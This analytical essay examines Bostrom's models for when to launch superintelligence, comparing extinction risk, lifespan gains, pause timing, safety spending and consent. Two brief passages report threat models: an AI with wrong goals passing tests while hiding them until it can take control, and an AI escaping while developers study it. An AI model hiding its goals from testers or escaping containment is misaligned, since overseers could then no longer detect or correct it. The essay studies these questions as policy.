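Bostrom thinks few people would accept a coin flip that either doubles their remaining lifespan or kills them immediately, and that they might refuse even with $10,000 or an extra year added to the prize. He is probably right, but the refusal doesn't show whether the value of a longer life has a ceiling, because someone with any of the curves considered here would refuse. With a larger prize, the choice would depend on the curve. Someone with η = 0.26 and 40 certain years would take the flip if heads brought at least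 102 years. Someone with κ = 1/40 and the same 40 years would refuse it even for immortality, because those years already provide 63% of the ceiling, which is worth more than a 50% chance of all of it.

Many people might well refuse a coin flip between death tonight and a thousand healthy years, but they could have reasons unrelated to the value of years, such as doubting the thousand years or having children who need them. The second reason doesn't apply to an AI launch, where the children would share their parents' fate. Risk aversion about length of life can't fully explain very strong refusals. Haggstrom guessed that few people would accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse for a chance to live to 1,000. For a ceiling to explain that, a person with 40 years left would need a κ of about 1/9. The same person would prefer 20 certain years to a 90% chance of 40, which seems far too timid.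 People who would refuse a 1% risk are more likely to be objecting to something else, such as the danger to everyone they love or a company taking the gamble for them.

Another way to be risk-averse is to give bad outcomes extra weight, which the philosopher Lara Buchak argues can be rational even for someone who values every year equally. Pettigrew's example about human extinction used such a rule, squaring the probability of the better outcome. If both lifespans are certain once the launch is over, launching is better when (1 − p)² × 1,400 is more than 40, and the cutoff falls from 97% to 83%. Squaring is a strong assumption, because it treats a 50% chance as 25%. If the cancer patients valued all years equally, their choice requires treating a 50% chance as only 40%. This corresponds to a power of 1.32 instead of 2, which gives a cutoff of 93%. *Prospect theory in the health domain* (2013)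 supports this reading of such choices, finding that people valued extra years almost equally and that pessimism about probabilities could explain their caution.

### Whether seventy years is a full life

Some people think that after enough years, a person has had everything that living longer could offer. Bostrom calls a simple version of this the "full cup" view, in which dying before about seventy is a misfortune but living much longer brings little further benefit. It differs from the better-known "fair innings" view in bioethics, which holds that everyone deserves a normal lifespan. If people normally lived to 500, a fair innings would presumably be 500 years, but on the full cup view, living far beyond seventy would still add little.

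The full-cup view makes the build-or-never cutoff very low for young people. Suppose a 33-year-old can expect to live 34 of the 37 years that remain before seventy, and a successful superintelligence would guarantee all 37. The cutoff is 1 − 34/37, or 8%. On this view, an 80-year-old would neither gain from extra years nor lose by dying. The view therefore strongly supports caution for the sake of the young and gives no reason to hurry for the sake of the old. Bostrom accepts that it would justify a significantly later launch. A higher quality of life could still justify more risk. If superintelligence also doubled the quality of the years before seventy, the 33-year-old's cutoff would be 54%.

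Bostrom rejects the view because he thinks it confuses old age with the conditions that now come with it. People over seventy often face illness, pain, loneliness and the loss of their independence, so many understandably don't want decades more of the same. A superintelligence that restored their health and kept their friends alive would remove most of their reasons for not wanting to live longer. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. Relatives and others who answered for the patients underestimated how much they valued their remaining time, and patients who were still alive a year later were even less willing to give any up.

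Both points count heavily against a limit at seventy. They also affect how to interpret the coin flip, since a 33-year-old who imagines doubling 40 remaining years may picture the last few decades in a nursing home. But the Barcelona students' answers are some evidence against this explanation. Bleichrodt and Pinto reasoned that if fear of frailty had caused the curvature, the curvature should have been stronger for years in good health than for years with back pain or migraine, and they found no significant difference.

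But the hospital patients were choosing how to spend a single year, so their answers don't show whether a 300th year would be as valuable as an 80th. Someone could remain perfectly healthy and still run out of things they wanted to do. They could presumably choose to stop living then, so the offer of a longer life wouldn't harm them, but the years they turned down wouldn't justify any risk. The cutoff therefore depends on when that happens. If every year is equally valuable until the age of 300 and worth nothing afterwards, the 33-year-old's cutoff is about 84%, instead of the 8% that follows from a limit at seventy.

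## How long to wait for safer AI

Suppose a 33-year-old would accept an 84% risk from launching superintelligence if the alternative were never having it. They should still wait if researchers could halve that risk within a few years. People should launch only once the risk is low enough that waiting longer would do more harm than good. That level is usually far below the highest risk they should accept if the only alternative were never building AI.

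Bostrom assumes safety research cuts the risk of launching by a fixed fraction each year. If the risk starts at p₀, it is p₀e^(−rt) after t years, where r is the continuous rate of decline. A risk that falls by 10% a year has an r of 0.105. As before, m₀ is the yearly death rate without superintelligence and m₁ is the rate after a successful launch.

Suppose the risk is now p and people consider waiting one more year. They gain a year of ordinary life. They also gain about r × p in the chance of a successful launch, which is worth 1/m₁, or 1,400 years. But a fraction m₀ of them die during the wait, and each loses a 1 − p chance of those 1,400 years. The gains and the loss are equal when

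rp/m₁ + 1 = m₀(1 − p)/m₁,

which gives the launch risk

p = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

With Bostrom's death rates of 1/40 and 1/1,400, the launch risk is 69% if research cuts the risk by 1% a year, 19% if it cuts it by 10%, and 3% if it cuts it by half. The time it takes to get there depends on the starting risk:

| Risk today | Falls 1% a year | 5% | 10% | 20% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
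| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | Launch now | Launch now | 8 months | 3.2 years | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | Launch now | 8.8 years | 9.4 years | 7.3 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 18 years | 14 years | 9.4 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

The best wait is shorter when safety improves very slowly or very quickly. If a 50% risk falls by 1% a year, a year's delay removes only half a percentage point of risk while 2.5% of people die. If the risk falls by 90% a year, nearly all of it is gone within two years, and waiting longer removes little more.

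### How many people die during a delay

These waits are too short for real people. A constant death rate that leaves an average of 40 years is 2.5% a year, but the world's 62 million annual deaths are only about 0.8% of its population. Most people alive today will die several decades from now, so a short delay deprives far fewer of them of the launch than Bostrom's formula implies. With 0.8% in place of 2.5%, the launch risk for 10% yearly progress falls from 19% to 6%, and the wait from a 50% risk grows from 9 years to 19. (The second figure is somewhat too high, because the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age.)

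The same reasoning gives a break-even rate for delay, which is the smallest fall in risk that makes another year of waiting worthwhile:

| Risk today | If 2.5% of people die each year | If 0.8% die each year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.3 percentage points | 0.7 |
| 20% | 1.9 | 0.6 |
| 50% | 1.2 | 0.3 |

The median estimate of the risk from AI in the 2023 survey of AI researchers was 5%. At that level, to justify a year's delay, the year's research would have to remove nearly half of the risk using Bostrom's death rate, but only about a seventh using the actual death rate.

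### Discounting, better lives and risk aversion

Bostrom extends the rule to people who discount the future, expect a better life after the launch, or are risk-averse about length of life. The table applies his formulas to a risk that starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. It also uses his 2.5% death rate, so the differences between rows matter more than the waits themselves.

| Assumptions | Launch risk | Wait |
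|---|---|---|
| Every year equal | 19% | 9.4 years |
| 3% discounting | 15% | 11.3 years |
| 3% discounting, life twice as good | 25% | 6.7 years |
| The same, with η = 0.26 | 21% | 8.4 years |
| The same, with η = 0.35 | 19% | 9.0 years |
| No discounting, value of years has a ceiling (κ = 1/20) | 13% | 12.5 years |

Discounting lengthens the wait if life is no better after the launch, because it shrinks the value of distant centuries more than the value of the next few decades. If life would be much better, discounting shortens the wait, because an impatient person also wants the improvement sooner. In this example, the switch happens when life after the launch is 23% better. Higher income alone can't improve life that much with γ = 2, since even infinite income would make life today only a sixth better.

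A better life after the launch shortens the wait only up to a point, because a larger gain makes it more important both to live until the launch and to survive it. Even if that life were infinitely good, someone with a 3% discount rate should wait 3.6 years for the risk to fall from 50% to 34%.

Mild risk aversion of the kind health economists have measured adds about two years to the wait. A ceiling adds three years in this example, but far more when safety research is slow. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, someone who values every year equally launches immediately, at a 50% risk. Someone with κ = 1/20 waits 56 years for the risk to reach 29%, even though three-quarters of the people in the model die in the meantime. Bostrom's conclusion that even substantial risk aversion changes little therefore depends on fairly fast safety progress as well as mild curvature.

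### Waiting when the gain is higher income

The curvature of utility over income, γ, has a larger effect. Suppose the planner in Jones's build-or-never model can also wait, that AI would raise growth from 2% to 10% a year, and that the risk falls by 10% a year. The planner should launch once the risk is down to about 6% if γ = 1, or about 1% if γ = 2. Starting from the survey mean of 16.2%, that means waiting 10 years with γ = 1 and 27 years with γ = 2. Starting from the median of 5%, the planner launches now with γ = 1 and waits 14 years with γ = 2. A planner with γ = 2 gives up very little by waiting, because people who are already rich gain little from becoming richer sooner.

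Houlden's extension of Jones's other model, in which people can switch the AI off, gives less support to pausing. It assumes 30% growth, a 1% yearly risk, and a six-month pause that cuts the yearly risk by a twentieth or a tenth. In most cases, the pause makes people worse off. A cautious planner in that model runs the AI for only a few years and so takes little total risk, which leaves less risk for a pause to reduce. If people can't switch the AI off after launching it, they can't limit their risk this way, and waiting becomes more valuable.

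### Waiting on behalf of humanity

People who care only whether humanity survives can use almost the same formula. They replace the death rate with the yearly chance that some other disaster ends humanity. Bostrom credits this impersonal rule to Damon Binder, who showed in 2021 that we should wait until the proportional improvement in the chance of surviving a launch equals the background hazard. If the hazard is m, the launch risk is

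p = m / (m + r).

If the background risk of extinction is 0.1% a year and progress cuts the risk from AI by 10% a year, it is best to launch once the risk from AI has fallen to 0.9%, which takes 38 years from a starting risk of 50%. In the person-affecting version, the threshold is 19% with Bostrom's death rate and 6% with the actual death rate. These thresholds are higher because a person's yearly risk of dying is much higher than humanity's background risk of extinction.

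The 38-year wait follows from treating survival as all that matters and leaving deaths from old age out of the calculation. It doesn't require valuing trillions of future lives. The same formula suggests why governments might launch earlier than is best for humanity. A government that saw a 1% yearly chance of its own destruction, and thought superintelligence would prevent it, would launch at a risk of 8.7%.

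### A burst of progress once the system exists

Safety research will probably advance at an uneven rate. Until a superintelligent system exists, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Once it exists, they can examine it directly, test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with the research. Bostrom therefore expects a "safety windfall" in the first weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and slower progress after that as the easier problems run out.

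An invented example shows how the initial fast drop in risk determines how long to pause. Suppose once the system is ready, the risk falls at a rate of 90% a year for three months, 50% a year for the next year, and 5% a year after that.

| Risk when the system is ready | After 3 months | After 15 months | Best pause if 2.5% die each year | Best pause if 0.8% die each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.8% | 1.4% | 3 months | 15 months |
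| 20% | 11% | 5.6% | 15 months | 15 months |
| 50% | 28% | 14% | 15 months | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 45% | 22% | 15 months | 13 years |

With Bostrom's death rate, people should launch when the burst ends, even at a 22% risk. With the real death rate, they should launch then only if the system was not too dangerous at the start. His finding that the best pause lasts months or a few years is therefore less secure for very dangerous systems than for moderately dangerous ones.

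Bostrom also finds that it is often best to speed up the work before the burst, so that researchers can start studying the real system sooner. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The advice is good only if the pause happens. Suppose 0.8% of people die each year, and the system would carry a 20% risk when ready, which the burst would cut to 5.6%. Getting there four years later would lower the initial risk to 16%. If both schedules include a pause, someone alive today has a 93% chance of surviving until a successful launch on the faster schedule and 92% on the slower one. Without the pause, the faster schedule gives only 80%. If the slower schedule makes the pause certain, the faster one is better only if it leaves at least an 86% chance of a pause.

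There are good reasons to doubt that it would. Bostrom himself writes that the leading developer is at most a few months ahead, much less than 15 months. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan notes that standard investment theory predicts that investors facing great uncertainty will wait, but the United States and China are accelerating even though they acknowledge that AI could cause a global catastrophe. Tan explains this as a race in which each side fears that the other will move first. A developer who hurries to reach the system early in order to pause later could make that race worse.

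### Tests and harm that nobody can undo

The formulas so far assume that people know the risk. Bostrom considers a case where the system's initial risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, which averages 50%. Researchers test the system repeatedly as they make it safer, and a system with risk p fails each test with probability p. If they ran one test immediately, a pass would lower the average estimate to 20% and a failure would raise it to 80%. It is therefore better to launch early if the system keeps passing, and keep working on it if it fails, than to fix a launch date in advance.

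This assumes that dangerous systems tend to fail. Shulman and Thornley warn in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that an AI with the wrong goals would have reason to perform well in training and hide those goals until AI systems were powerful enough to take control. If every dangerous system passed, a pass would leave the estimate at 50%.

The value of information also depends on what people could do after bad news. Jones's paper on safety spending reports that Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman found it can be best to delay adopting a transformative technology when its harms are irreversible. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the AI would kill everyone and an 80% chance that it is perfectly safe, and a year's research would reveal which. For someone who expects to live 1,400 years if the AI succeeds, the gains and losses from waiting that year are almost exactly equal.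 There is a one-in-five chance that the research would lead people to cancel the launch and keep their ordinary 40 years, which is a gain of eight years on average, but 0.8% of people would die before the launch.

The research is clearly worthwhile for Jones's planner with γ = 2, who expects only faster growth from AI, because this planner considers life without AI nearly as good as life with it. In the model's units, launching now is worth 273, never launching is worth 325, and waiting for the research results is worth 338. Someone who hopes for a much longer life gains more from research that can repair a dangerous system than from research that can only identify one.

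### A cure for ageing that comes first

People alive today would lose much less by waiting if researchers cured ageing without superintelligence. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that the rate of age-related decline will drop by 90% within five years. They could then wait 50 years for safer AI with a lower risk of dying in that time than they now face over ten years.

His formula gives a much longer wait if the death rate falls to 1/1,400 before the launch and superintelligence would then double the quality of life without lengthening it. With no discounting and a risk that falls 10% a year, the wait from an initial 50% risk rises from 9 years to 47, and the risk accepted at launch drops to 0.3%. If superintelligence would not improve the quality of life either, there would be no reason to accept any risk.

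The same cure lengthens the wait less when people are impatient for the better life. With a 3% discount rate, the wait grows only from 7 years to 14. If AI systems just short of superintelligence instead made the world more dangerous and doubled the death rate, the wait would halve to about 3 years. Bostrom considers such a rise in mortality more likely than a quick fall.

### Pausing early or late

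Bostrom favors a pause at the last moment, but this requires a system to be safe until its developers launch it. In Gan's model, an AI can also escape while people study it. In the 18-month full-speed example, three-quarters of the danger comes in the last three months. By the end, the chance of losing control within a single month is about 70%, so a pause at that point would leave people with the most dangerous system they had built.

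In Gan's model, pausing for a month reduces the danger ahead by as much as the month's research achieves, but adds a month of danger from the current system. If the developer then continues along its original path, pausing helps until almost 16 months into the 18-month period. If it moves the paused research computing to safety, pausing helps until nearly month 17, and if it uses all its computing power to serve customers, until nearly month 15.

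Even a pause in which people learn nothing can reduce risk if it comes early. Gan finds that a 12-month pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by almost five percentage points, because the supply of computing power keeps growing and the developer later passes through the dangerous stages more quickly. The same pause raises the risk if it starts after about month 13. For the early pause, Gan assumes that rushing does not make each advance more dangerous. If it does, catching up with the unused computing power could be riskier than steady progress would have been.

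Safety research makes an early pause far more valuable. In the same example, a 12-month pause at the start, with the freed computing power used for safety research, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. Pausing later is better only if stronger systems make the research more productive and early lessons lose much of their value. When Gan assumes that productivity triples and half of the early knowledge becomes useless, the best pause starts after nine months and leaves a 27% risk of catastrophe, compared with 30% for an immediate pause. Whether to pause early or late depends mostly on whether developers can contain a finished system while they study it.

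Gan also asks whether a regulator could promise both to cap monthly risk and to limit the delay to a year. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as his example assumes, no schedule could meet both limits. At 69%, a developer could meet them by spending a year on safety alone and then using all its spare computing power for safety while it caught up. Customers would lose about 13% of the value of five years of AI services, and the chance of catastrophe would be 8%.

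### Paying for safety instead of waiting

Faster safety research can make a launch both earlier and safer. In Bostrom's formula, with a starting risk of 50%, doubling the yearly fall in risk from 10% to 20% shortens the best wait from 9.4 years to 7.3 and cuts the risk at launch from 19% to 10%. Each year of delay means that about 0.8% of people die before the launch. If each death is valued at $10 million, as is usual in the United States, a year's delay costs about $80,000 per person, close to the country's annual GDP per person. So it would be worth spending a great deal to get the same safety without the wait.

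Jones's paper on safety spending compares the danger from AI to Covid-19. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP to limit a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. His main case assumes a 1% chance that AI kills everyone within ten years. Spending could remove at most half of this risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. Under these assumptions, the best choice is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. If people also give some weight to future generations, counting as many future people as are alive today, the best spending level rises to 29.5% of GDP.

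Spending on safety is justified only if the first dollar buys more than a dollar's worth of safety. In the main case, it buys about three dollars' worth. If spending were five times less effective, it would buy less than a dollar's worth, and the best amount to spend would be zero. Jones ran 10 million simulations with different values for the size of the risk, the effectiveness of spending and the value of life. The best share of GDP to spend averaged 8.1%, but it was zero in a third of the simulations. Nobody has measured how much safety a billion dollars buys, so the average is a weak guide to a budget, but it is stronger evidence that finding out would be worth a lot of money.

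Shulman and Thornley reach a similar conclusion using the standard methods of US government agencies. They propose measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters that would cost less than $400 billion over a decade, and assume these would cut the chance of a catastrophe killing at least five billion people by 0.1 percentage points. That would save 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million per life, discounted at 7% a year for ten years, the benefit is $646 billion. About 80% of it goes to Americans already alive.

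Most of that money would go to preventing pandemics, and AI safety and governance would get at most $10 billion. By the same arithmetic, spending $10 billion on AI is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by about one in 65,000. That is much easier to achieve than the break-even rate for delay, which requires a year's wait to lower the risk by more than half a percentage point unless the risk is very high. People who reject a pause because of the deaths it would cause therefore still have good reason to support more spending on safety.

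Money can't replace all waiting, though, because some experiments have to follow the results of earlier ones, and researchers can't study a finished system before it exists. Shulman and Thornley also note that very cautious regulation could deprive people alive today of cures, whereas their proposed measures would not.

### How a pause can backfire

A pause can also fail to improve safety as intended. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways this could happen. Developers might move to less careful countries, or governments might exempt military projects, which get less outside scrutiny. A pause that came too early might look pointless and leave people unwilling to pause again when it would help. Enforcing a strict ban could require dangerous powers of surveillance and control.

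A pause could also become permanent. Suppose a five-year pause would cut the risk from 20% to 10%. For someone who expects 1,400 years of life if the launch succeeds, the pause is worthwhile only if the chance that it becomes permanent is below about 8%. Bostrom describes how a pause meant to be temporary might never end, because the people in charge could prefer "not today" whenever the launch date arrived, particularly if they were always young and healthy enough to wait. A person with more to lose from a launch, such as Jones's planner with γ = 2, would worry much less about a permanent pause.

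A pause is least likely to become permanent when the leading developer pauses alone, because it ends once a competitor catches up, but it may last only months. A government moratorium can last longer, and Bostrom thinks it is more likely to continue after it has served its purpose if it results from a broad political movement against AI than if officials adopt it for technical reasons. A worldwide ban could stop work from moving abroad, but it would leave nowhere for development to resume. Bostrom sees more promise in a limited agreement between the United States and China to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that the biggest data centers are idle.

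## Whose attitude to risk should count when everyone shares the outcome

Jones admits that his planner treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than a tenth of the population dying, although many people feel the two should not count the same. The difference matters for AI because everyone shares the outcome of a launch or a worldwide pause.

Suppose instead that a planner values the square root of the number of survivors. If 100 people each separately face a 10% risk of death, about 90 survive, which the planner values at about 9.49. If they share a single 5% risk, so that either all live or all die, the expected value is 0.95 × 10, or 9.5. This planner therefore finds a 5% chance of losing everyone about as bad as separate 10% risks for each person.

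Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, call this catastrophe aversion. A catastrophe-averse planner choosing between two risks with the same expected number of deaths prefers the one in which deaths are less likely to come all at once. Catastrophe acceptance is the opposite preference. Standard cost-benefit analysis is neutral, like Jones's planner, because it multiplies the expected number of deaths by the value of a life.

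### Why equality can favor a shared fate

Concern for equality can lead people to accept a risk of catastrophe. The economist Thomas Schelling imagined a family of four choosing among four aircraft, one of which is defective. Splitting up doesn't improve anyone's chance of survival, but flying together nearly removes the risk that some of them will have to mourn the others.

Marc Fleurbaey proposed a formula in 2010 that has a similar effect. For each possible outcome, his planner finds the level of welfare that, if everyone had it, would be as good as the actual distribution, and then averages those levels across the outcomes. If everyone lives or everyone dies, there is no inequality to adjust for. If 90 people out of 100 live, the planner values the outcome at less than 90% of everyone living because survival is unequal. In a simple version, the planner squares the share who survive, so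 90 survivors are worth 81% as much as 100. This planner considers a separate 10% risk of death for each person as bad as a 19% chance that everyone dies.

Equalizing people's risks can also conflict with avoiding catastrophe. Suppose ten people in a group of 100 are certain to die and the rest are safe. Giving each person an independent 10% risk instead is fairer, but it creates a 7% chance that 15 or more die. Ralph Keeney showed in 1980 that this conflict is unavoidable when people's risks are independent. His result is less relevant to an AI launch, because one event would decide everyone's fate.

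A failed launch would kill everyone at once, unlike ageing, which mostly kills people separately. Roughly a tenth of the people alive today will die over the next twelve years, and about half over the next forty. The table shows the highest extinction risk each planner would accept for an AI that saved exactly those people and changed nothing else.

| What the planner values | AI saves one person in ten | AI saves half of all people |
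|---|---|---|
| Square root of the share who survive | 5% | 29% |
| Share who survive | 10% | 50% |
| Square of the share who survive | 19% | 75% |

Only the planner who dislikes unequal outcomes would accept a 16.2% risk, the mean estimate in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, when counting survivors over twelve years, but all three planners would accept it over forty years. The period over which a planner counts survivors therefore matters at least as much as the planner's attitude to catastrophe. If newborns count as replacements for people who die, ageing doesn't reduce the number of people alive, and none of the three planners would accept any risk to prevent it.

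Catastrophe aversion also makes waiting more attractive. At a 5% risk, a one-year delay in which 0.8% of people die is worthwhile for the neutral planner if it cuts the risk by about 0.8 percentage points. (The earlier figure of 0.7 also counted the extra year of ordinary life.) The square-root planner needs a cut of only 0.4 points, and the planner who squares the share of survivors needs 1.5.

### When a planner overrides everyone

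Both departures from simple addition can lead a planner to choose an option that everyone would reject because it makes each of them more likely to die. The square-root planner would choose separate 8% risks of death over a shared 5% risk. The planner who dislikes inequality would choose a shared 15% risk over separate 10% risks.

Economists usually consider this a serious defect. It is less serious if people care whether humanity survives, because they might then prefer the separate risks of 8%. Catastrophe aversion is easier to defend when it reflects what people want than when it is the planner's own preference. The argument from equality is harder to defend in the case of extinction, because a planner who values outcomes by the square of the share of people who survive gives almost no value to whether the last 1% of humanity survives, and few people who care about fairness would want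 that.

### How people judge large disasters

Most surveys suggest that people are not catastrophe-averse. Rheinberger and Treich list 19 sets of results from hypothetical choices about other people's lives. Thirteen showed catastrophe acceptance, three showed aversion and three were mixed. In a study of the London Underground, 67% of 222 people thought 25 to 30 deaths in separate accidents were worse than the same number in a single accident, and 20% thought the reverse. The exceptions include a study of nuclear accidents and a study of 22 senior French officials, who were strongly averse to large disasters.

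Some of the likely reasons for these answers are poor guides to policy. People struggle to feel the difference between 100 deaths and 1,000, so they may judge the larger accident to be less than ten times as bad. Participants in a study of road accidents said planners should be held responsible for repeated small accidents but excused rare large ones as random. It would be hard to excuse AI developers on those grounds if they believe their technology might kill everyone.

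The wording of a question can also change which option the majority chooses. In a well-known experiment, people choose between two programs to fight a disease expected to kill 600 people. One saves 200 of them for certain, and the other has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When Druckman repeated the experiment in 2001, 68% chose the certain option when the question described the outcomes as lives saved, 23% when it described them as deaths, and 43% when it included both descriptions.

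Some European regulators are stricter than the public seems to be. They limit how often accidents of each size may happen, and the catastrophe-averse limits require an accident ten times as deadly to be more than ten times as rare. Even a neutral limit, which requires it to be exactly ten times as rare, would rule out risky AI. A regulator who tolerated an accident killing ten or more people once every thousand years would tolerate the deaths of eight billion people only once every 800 billion years. But regulators apply these limits before considering benefits, and designed them for factories and power stations.

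Most of the surveys described events with fewer than 1,000 deaths, in a society that would carry on afterwards. Future of Life Institute's *The psychology of existential risk* (2019) describes research on human extinction. Derek Parfit had compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the first war, and expected most people to disagree. Most participants did disagree, although they judged extinction very bad and wanted governments to spend money on preventing it. More of them agreed with Parfit when the question drew attention to the long-term consequences.

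Even the square-root planner disagrees with Parfit, because that planner counts the death of 99% of people as a loss of 90% of all value. Agreeing with him would require raising the share of survivors to a power below 0.15, instead of 0.5. At 0.15, a 1.6% chance of everyone dying would be as bad as a separate 10% risk of death for each person. Parfit's view makes more sense as concern for the future generations that extinction would prevent than as an extreme dislike of many deaths at once.

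### Differences in wealth, age and health

A shared risk means a larger sacrifice for some people than for others. Jones notes that poor people should be more willing than rich people to gamble their lives for higher living standards, because extra income benefits them more. How much more willing depends on γ. The table shows the extinction risk that different people would accept for an AI that made everyone ten times richer permanently, if incomes would otherwise stay the same.

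| Present consumption | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Half the American average | 30% | 26% |
| American average | 28% | 13% |
| Twice the average | 26% | 6% |
| Ten times the average | 22% | 1% |

With γ = 1, wealth hardly matters. With γ = 2, someone with half the average wealth accepts four times the risk that someone with twice the average does. By this reasoning, the well-paid people who run AI companies should be among the most cautious, but they may expect a larger share of the benefits than most people. Bostrom mentions that people who take part in a successful launch could gain disproportionate profits and glory, and that citizens of the leading country might benefit more than others. If little of the new wealth reached poor people, their willingness to gamble for it would not be a reason to launch.

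Age divides people more sharply. The next table uses Bostrom's timing model with 3% discounting, a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year, and life after the launch that is twice as good as the average life today.

| Person | Best wait |
|---|---|
| 40 years left, average quality of life | 6.7 years |
| 40 years left, life half as good as average | 5.0 years |
| 40 years left, life a fifth as good as average | 4.1 years |
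| 9 years left, average quality of life | None |

A very hard life shortens the best wait by less than three years, while for someone with nine years left to live, an immediate launch is best at a 50% risk. Illness can shorten the wait for both reasons, because a sick person may have a worse life and fewer years left.

### Whether priority for the worse off shortens the wait

Prioritarians think a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off. Bostrom argues that this favors an earlier launch, because badly off people have less to lose and more to gain, and the old and sick are less able to wait for better odds. He argues that this holds for poor countries despite their younger populations, because their people still have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries.

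His argument works if the planner gives priority to people with few years left. Suppose nine people in ten are 30 years old and the rest are 80. Launching AI carries a 20% risk of failure today and would carry a 10% risk in ten years. Success gives each person 1,400 more years. About 99% of the young would survive the wait, but only 45% of the old. Waiting raises a 30-year-old's average remaining life from 1,120 years to 1,257, and cuts an 80-year-old's from 1,120 to 574. Waiting gives more years in total, but launching now is better if the planner counts an old person's years at least 2.3 times as much as a young person's.

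A planner could instead give priority to the people whose lives turn out shortest. This strengthens the case for waiting, because a failed launch would create the worst-off people. Someone it kills at 30 ends up much worse off than someone who dies of old age at 85. If the planner values each whole life by the logarithm of its length, launching now is better only if old people's interests get more than 3.1 times the weight of young people's. The same formula fits a planner who thinks later years add less to a life.

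Bostrom considers ranking people by the total length of life they could expect without AI. He suggests that in rich countries, people of about 80 would then be the worst off, because the young can look forward to decades of medical progress and centenarians have already lived longer. He rejects giving priority to people merely because they have lived fewer years so far. If a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old would both die at 30 without a treatment, and there is only one dose, he doubts that the 10-year-old has the stronger claim. That seems right, since the two lives would otherwise be equally short. But the example doesn't involve a treatment that might kill the patients, so it doesn't settle how to weigh the interests of people whom launching advanced AI could make worse off.

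### Asking the people at risk

If everyone in the two-age example voted in their own interest, waiting would win by nine to one, even though each old person would lose four times as many years as each young person would gain. A vote counts how many people prefer an option, regardless of how much they stand to gain or lose.

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, objects that AI companies haven't asked anyone for permission to put them at risk. He contrasts the companies with a taxi driver who asks permission to jump a rising drawbridge, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. Any sensible passenger would refuse.

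Doctors normally need a patient's informed consent before a risky treatment. Häggström doubts that this standard can apply to projects that affect everyone. If each person had a veto, almost no large project could go ahead, and without a veto, people can't opt out. He asks instead for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In his 2026 reply to Bostrom, Häggström calls for consent from at least a solid majority of the world's population. He considers Bostrom's silence about consent elitist.

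A consent rule also determines whose attitude to risk prevails. For example, five people might accept extinction risks of up to 0%, 1%, 2%, 10% and 60%. If all five must agree, they can accept no risk. If four must agree, the limit is 1%, and with a simple majority it is 2%. Averaging their limits would give almost 15%.

The default matters as much as the size of the majority. If a launch would go ahead unless four of the five objected, the same people would allow a risk of up to 10%. Häggström treats not building as the default, yet people who will die of old age haven't consented to a ban either. There is still a good reason for his choice, because extinction is irreversible, while voters who decide to wait can change their minds later, though too late for those who die in the meantime.

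Consent would also have to cover the combined risk from successive AI models. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest extinction risk a person would accept in return for AI, and he puts his own at 2%. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If every release carried a 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

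Häggström gives no specific limit, saying only that it is far below the present risk, which he puts in double digits. He has also declined to offer a calculation about a world with superintelligent AI, because he thinks such a world is too unfamiliar for any model to be precise enough and the numbers would only be decoration. That is a reasonable doubt about many of the cutoffs in this debate. But voters can't give informed consent without some estimate of the risk, so his own proposal also needs at least rough numbers.

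### Killing 97% to benefit 3%

In a footnote, Bostrom writes that his probability of doom could also stand for the expected share of people who die when superintelligence launches. As a critic objected in an online discussion of the paper, his build-or-never model would therefore also justify definitely killing almost 97% of people for the sake of the rest. The critic added that anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think the AI gamble is worse, because survivors of the killing could rebuild. The same objection applies to the timing models. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best time to launch in Bostrom's basic model is when the risk reaches 32%, which is equivalent in the model to killing about a third of humanity.

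Bostrom replied that the build-or-never model isn't meant to show that such a risk is acceptable. This is fair, but then the model can't justify a launch by itself. He also suggested that killing a random group of people may differ morally from allowing technology to progress. That distinction applies better to a bystander than to a developer who decides to launch.

He added that choosing the victims by lottery would equalize people's chances but leave their outcomes radically unequal, which matters to some egalitarians. The planner who squares the share of survivors also ranks the mass killing below the gamble, because certain death for 97% of people leaves 0.09% of the original value, compared with 3% for the gamble. The square-root planner ranks the mass killing above the gamble, because it leaves 17% of the value. A dislike of inequality can explain why the mass killing is worse than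 the gamble, but it doesn't make the gamble acceptable.

### What polls can show about attitudes to risk

Häggström expects that most people would refuse Bostrom's gamble. If so, he thinks it would be paternalistic to override them on the grounds that they misunderstand their own preferences. Bostrom accepts that people's stated preferences may differ from their narrow interests. They may care about relatives and later generations, have different beliefs about how dangerous AI is, misjudge what is good for them, or give the answer that sounds most respectable.

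Most polls about extinction measure beliefs about probability. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* (2026) reports the audience's answers to the question about extinction or disempowerment from the 2023 survey of AI researchers, with an added parenthesis containing the word "unimpeded". Before the event, the audience's median answer was in the 40–60% range and its mean was 50.5%, compared with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among the researchers. The audience chose to attend an event on the subject, which probably explains part of the gap. They also answered more than two years after the researchers, following a good deal of AI progress, and chose from ranges instead of naming a figure.

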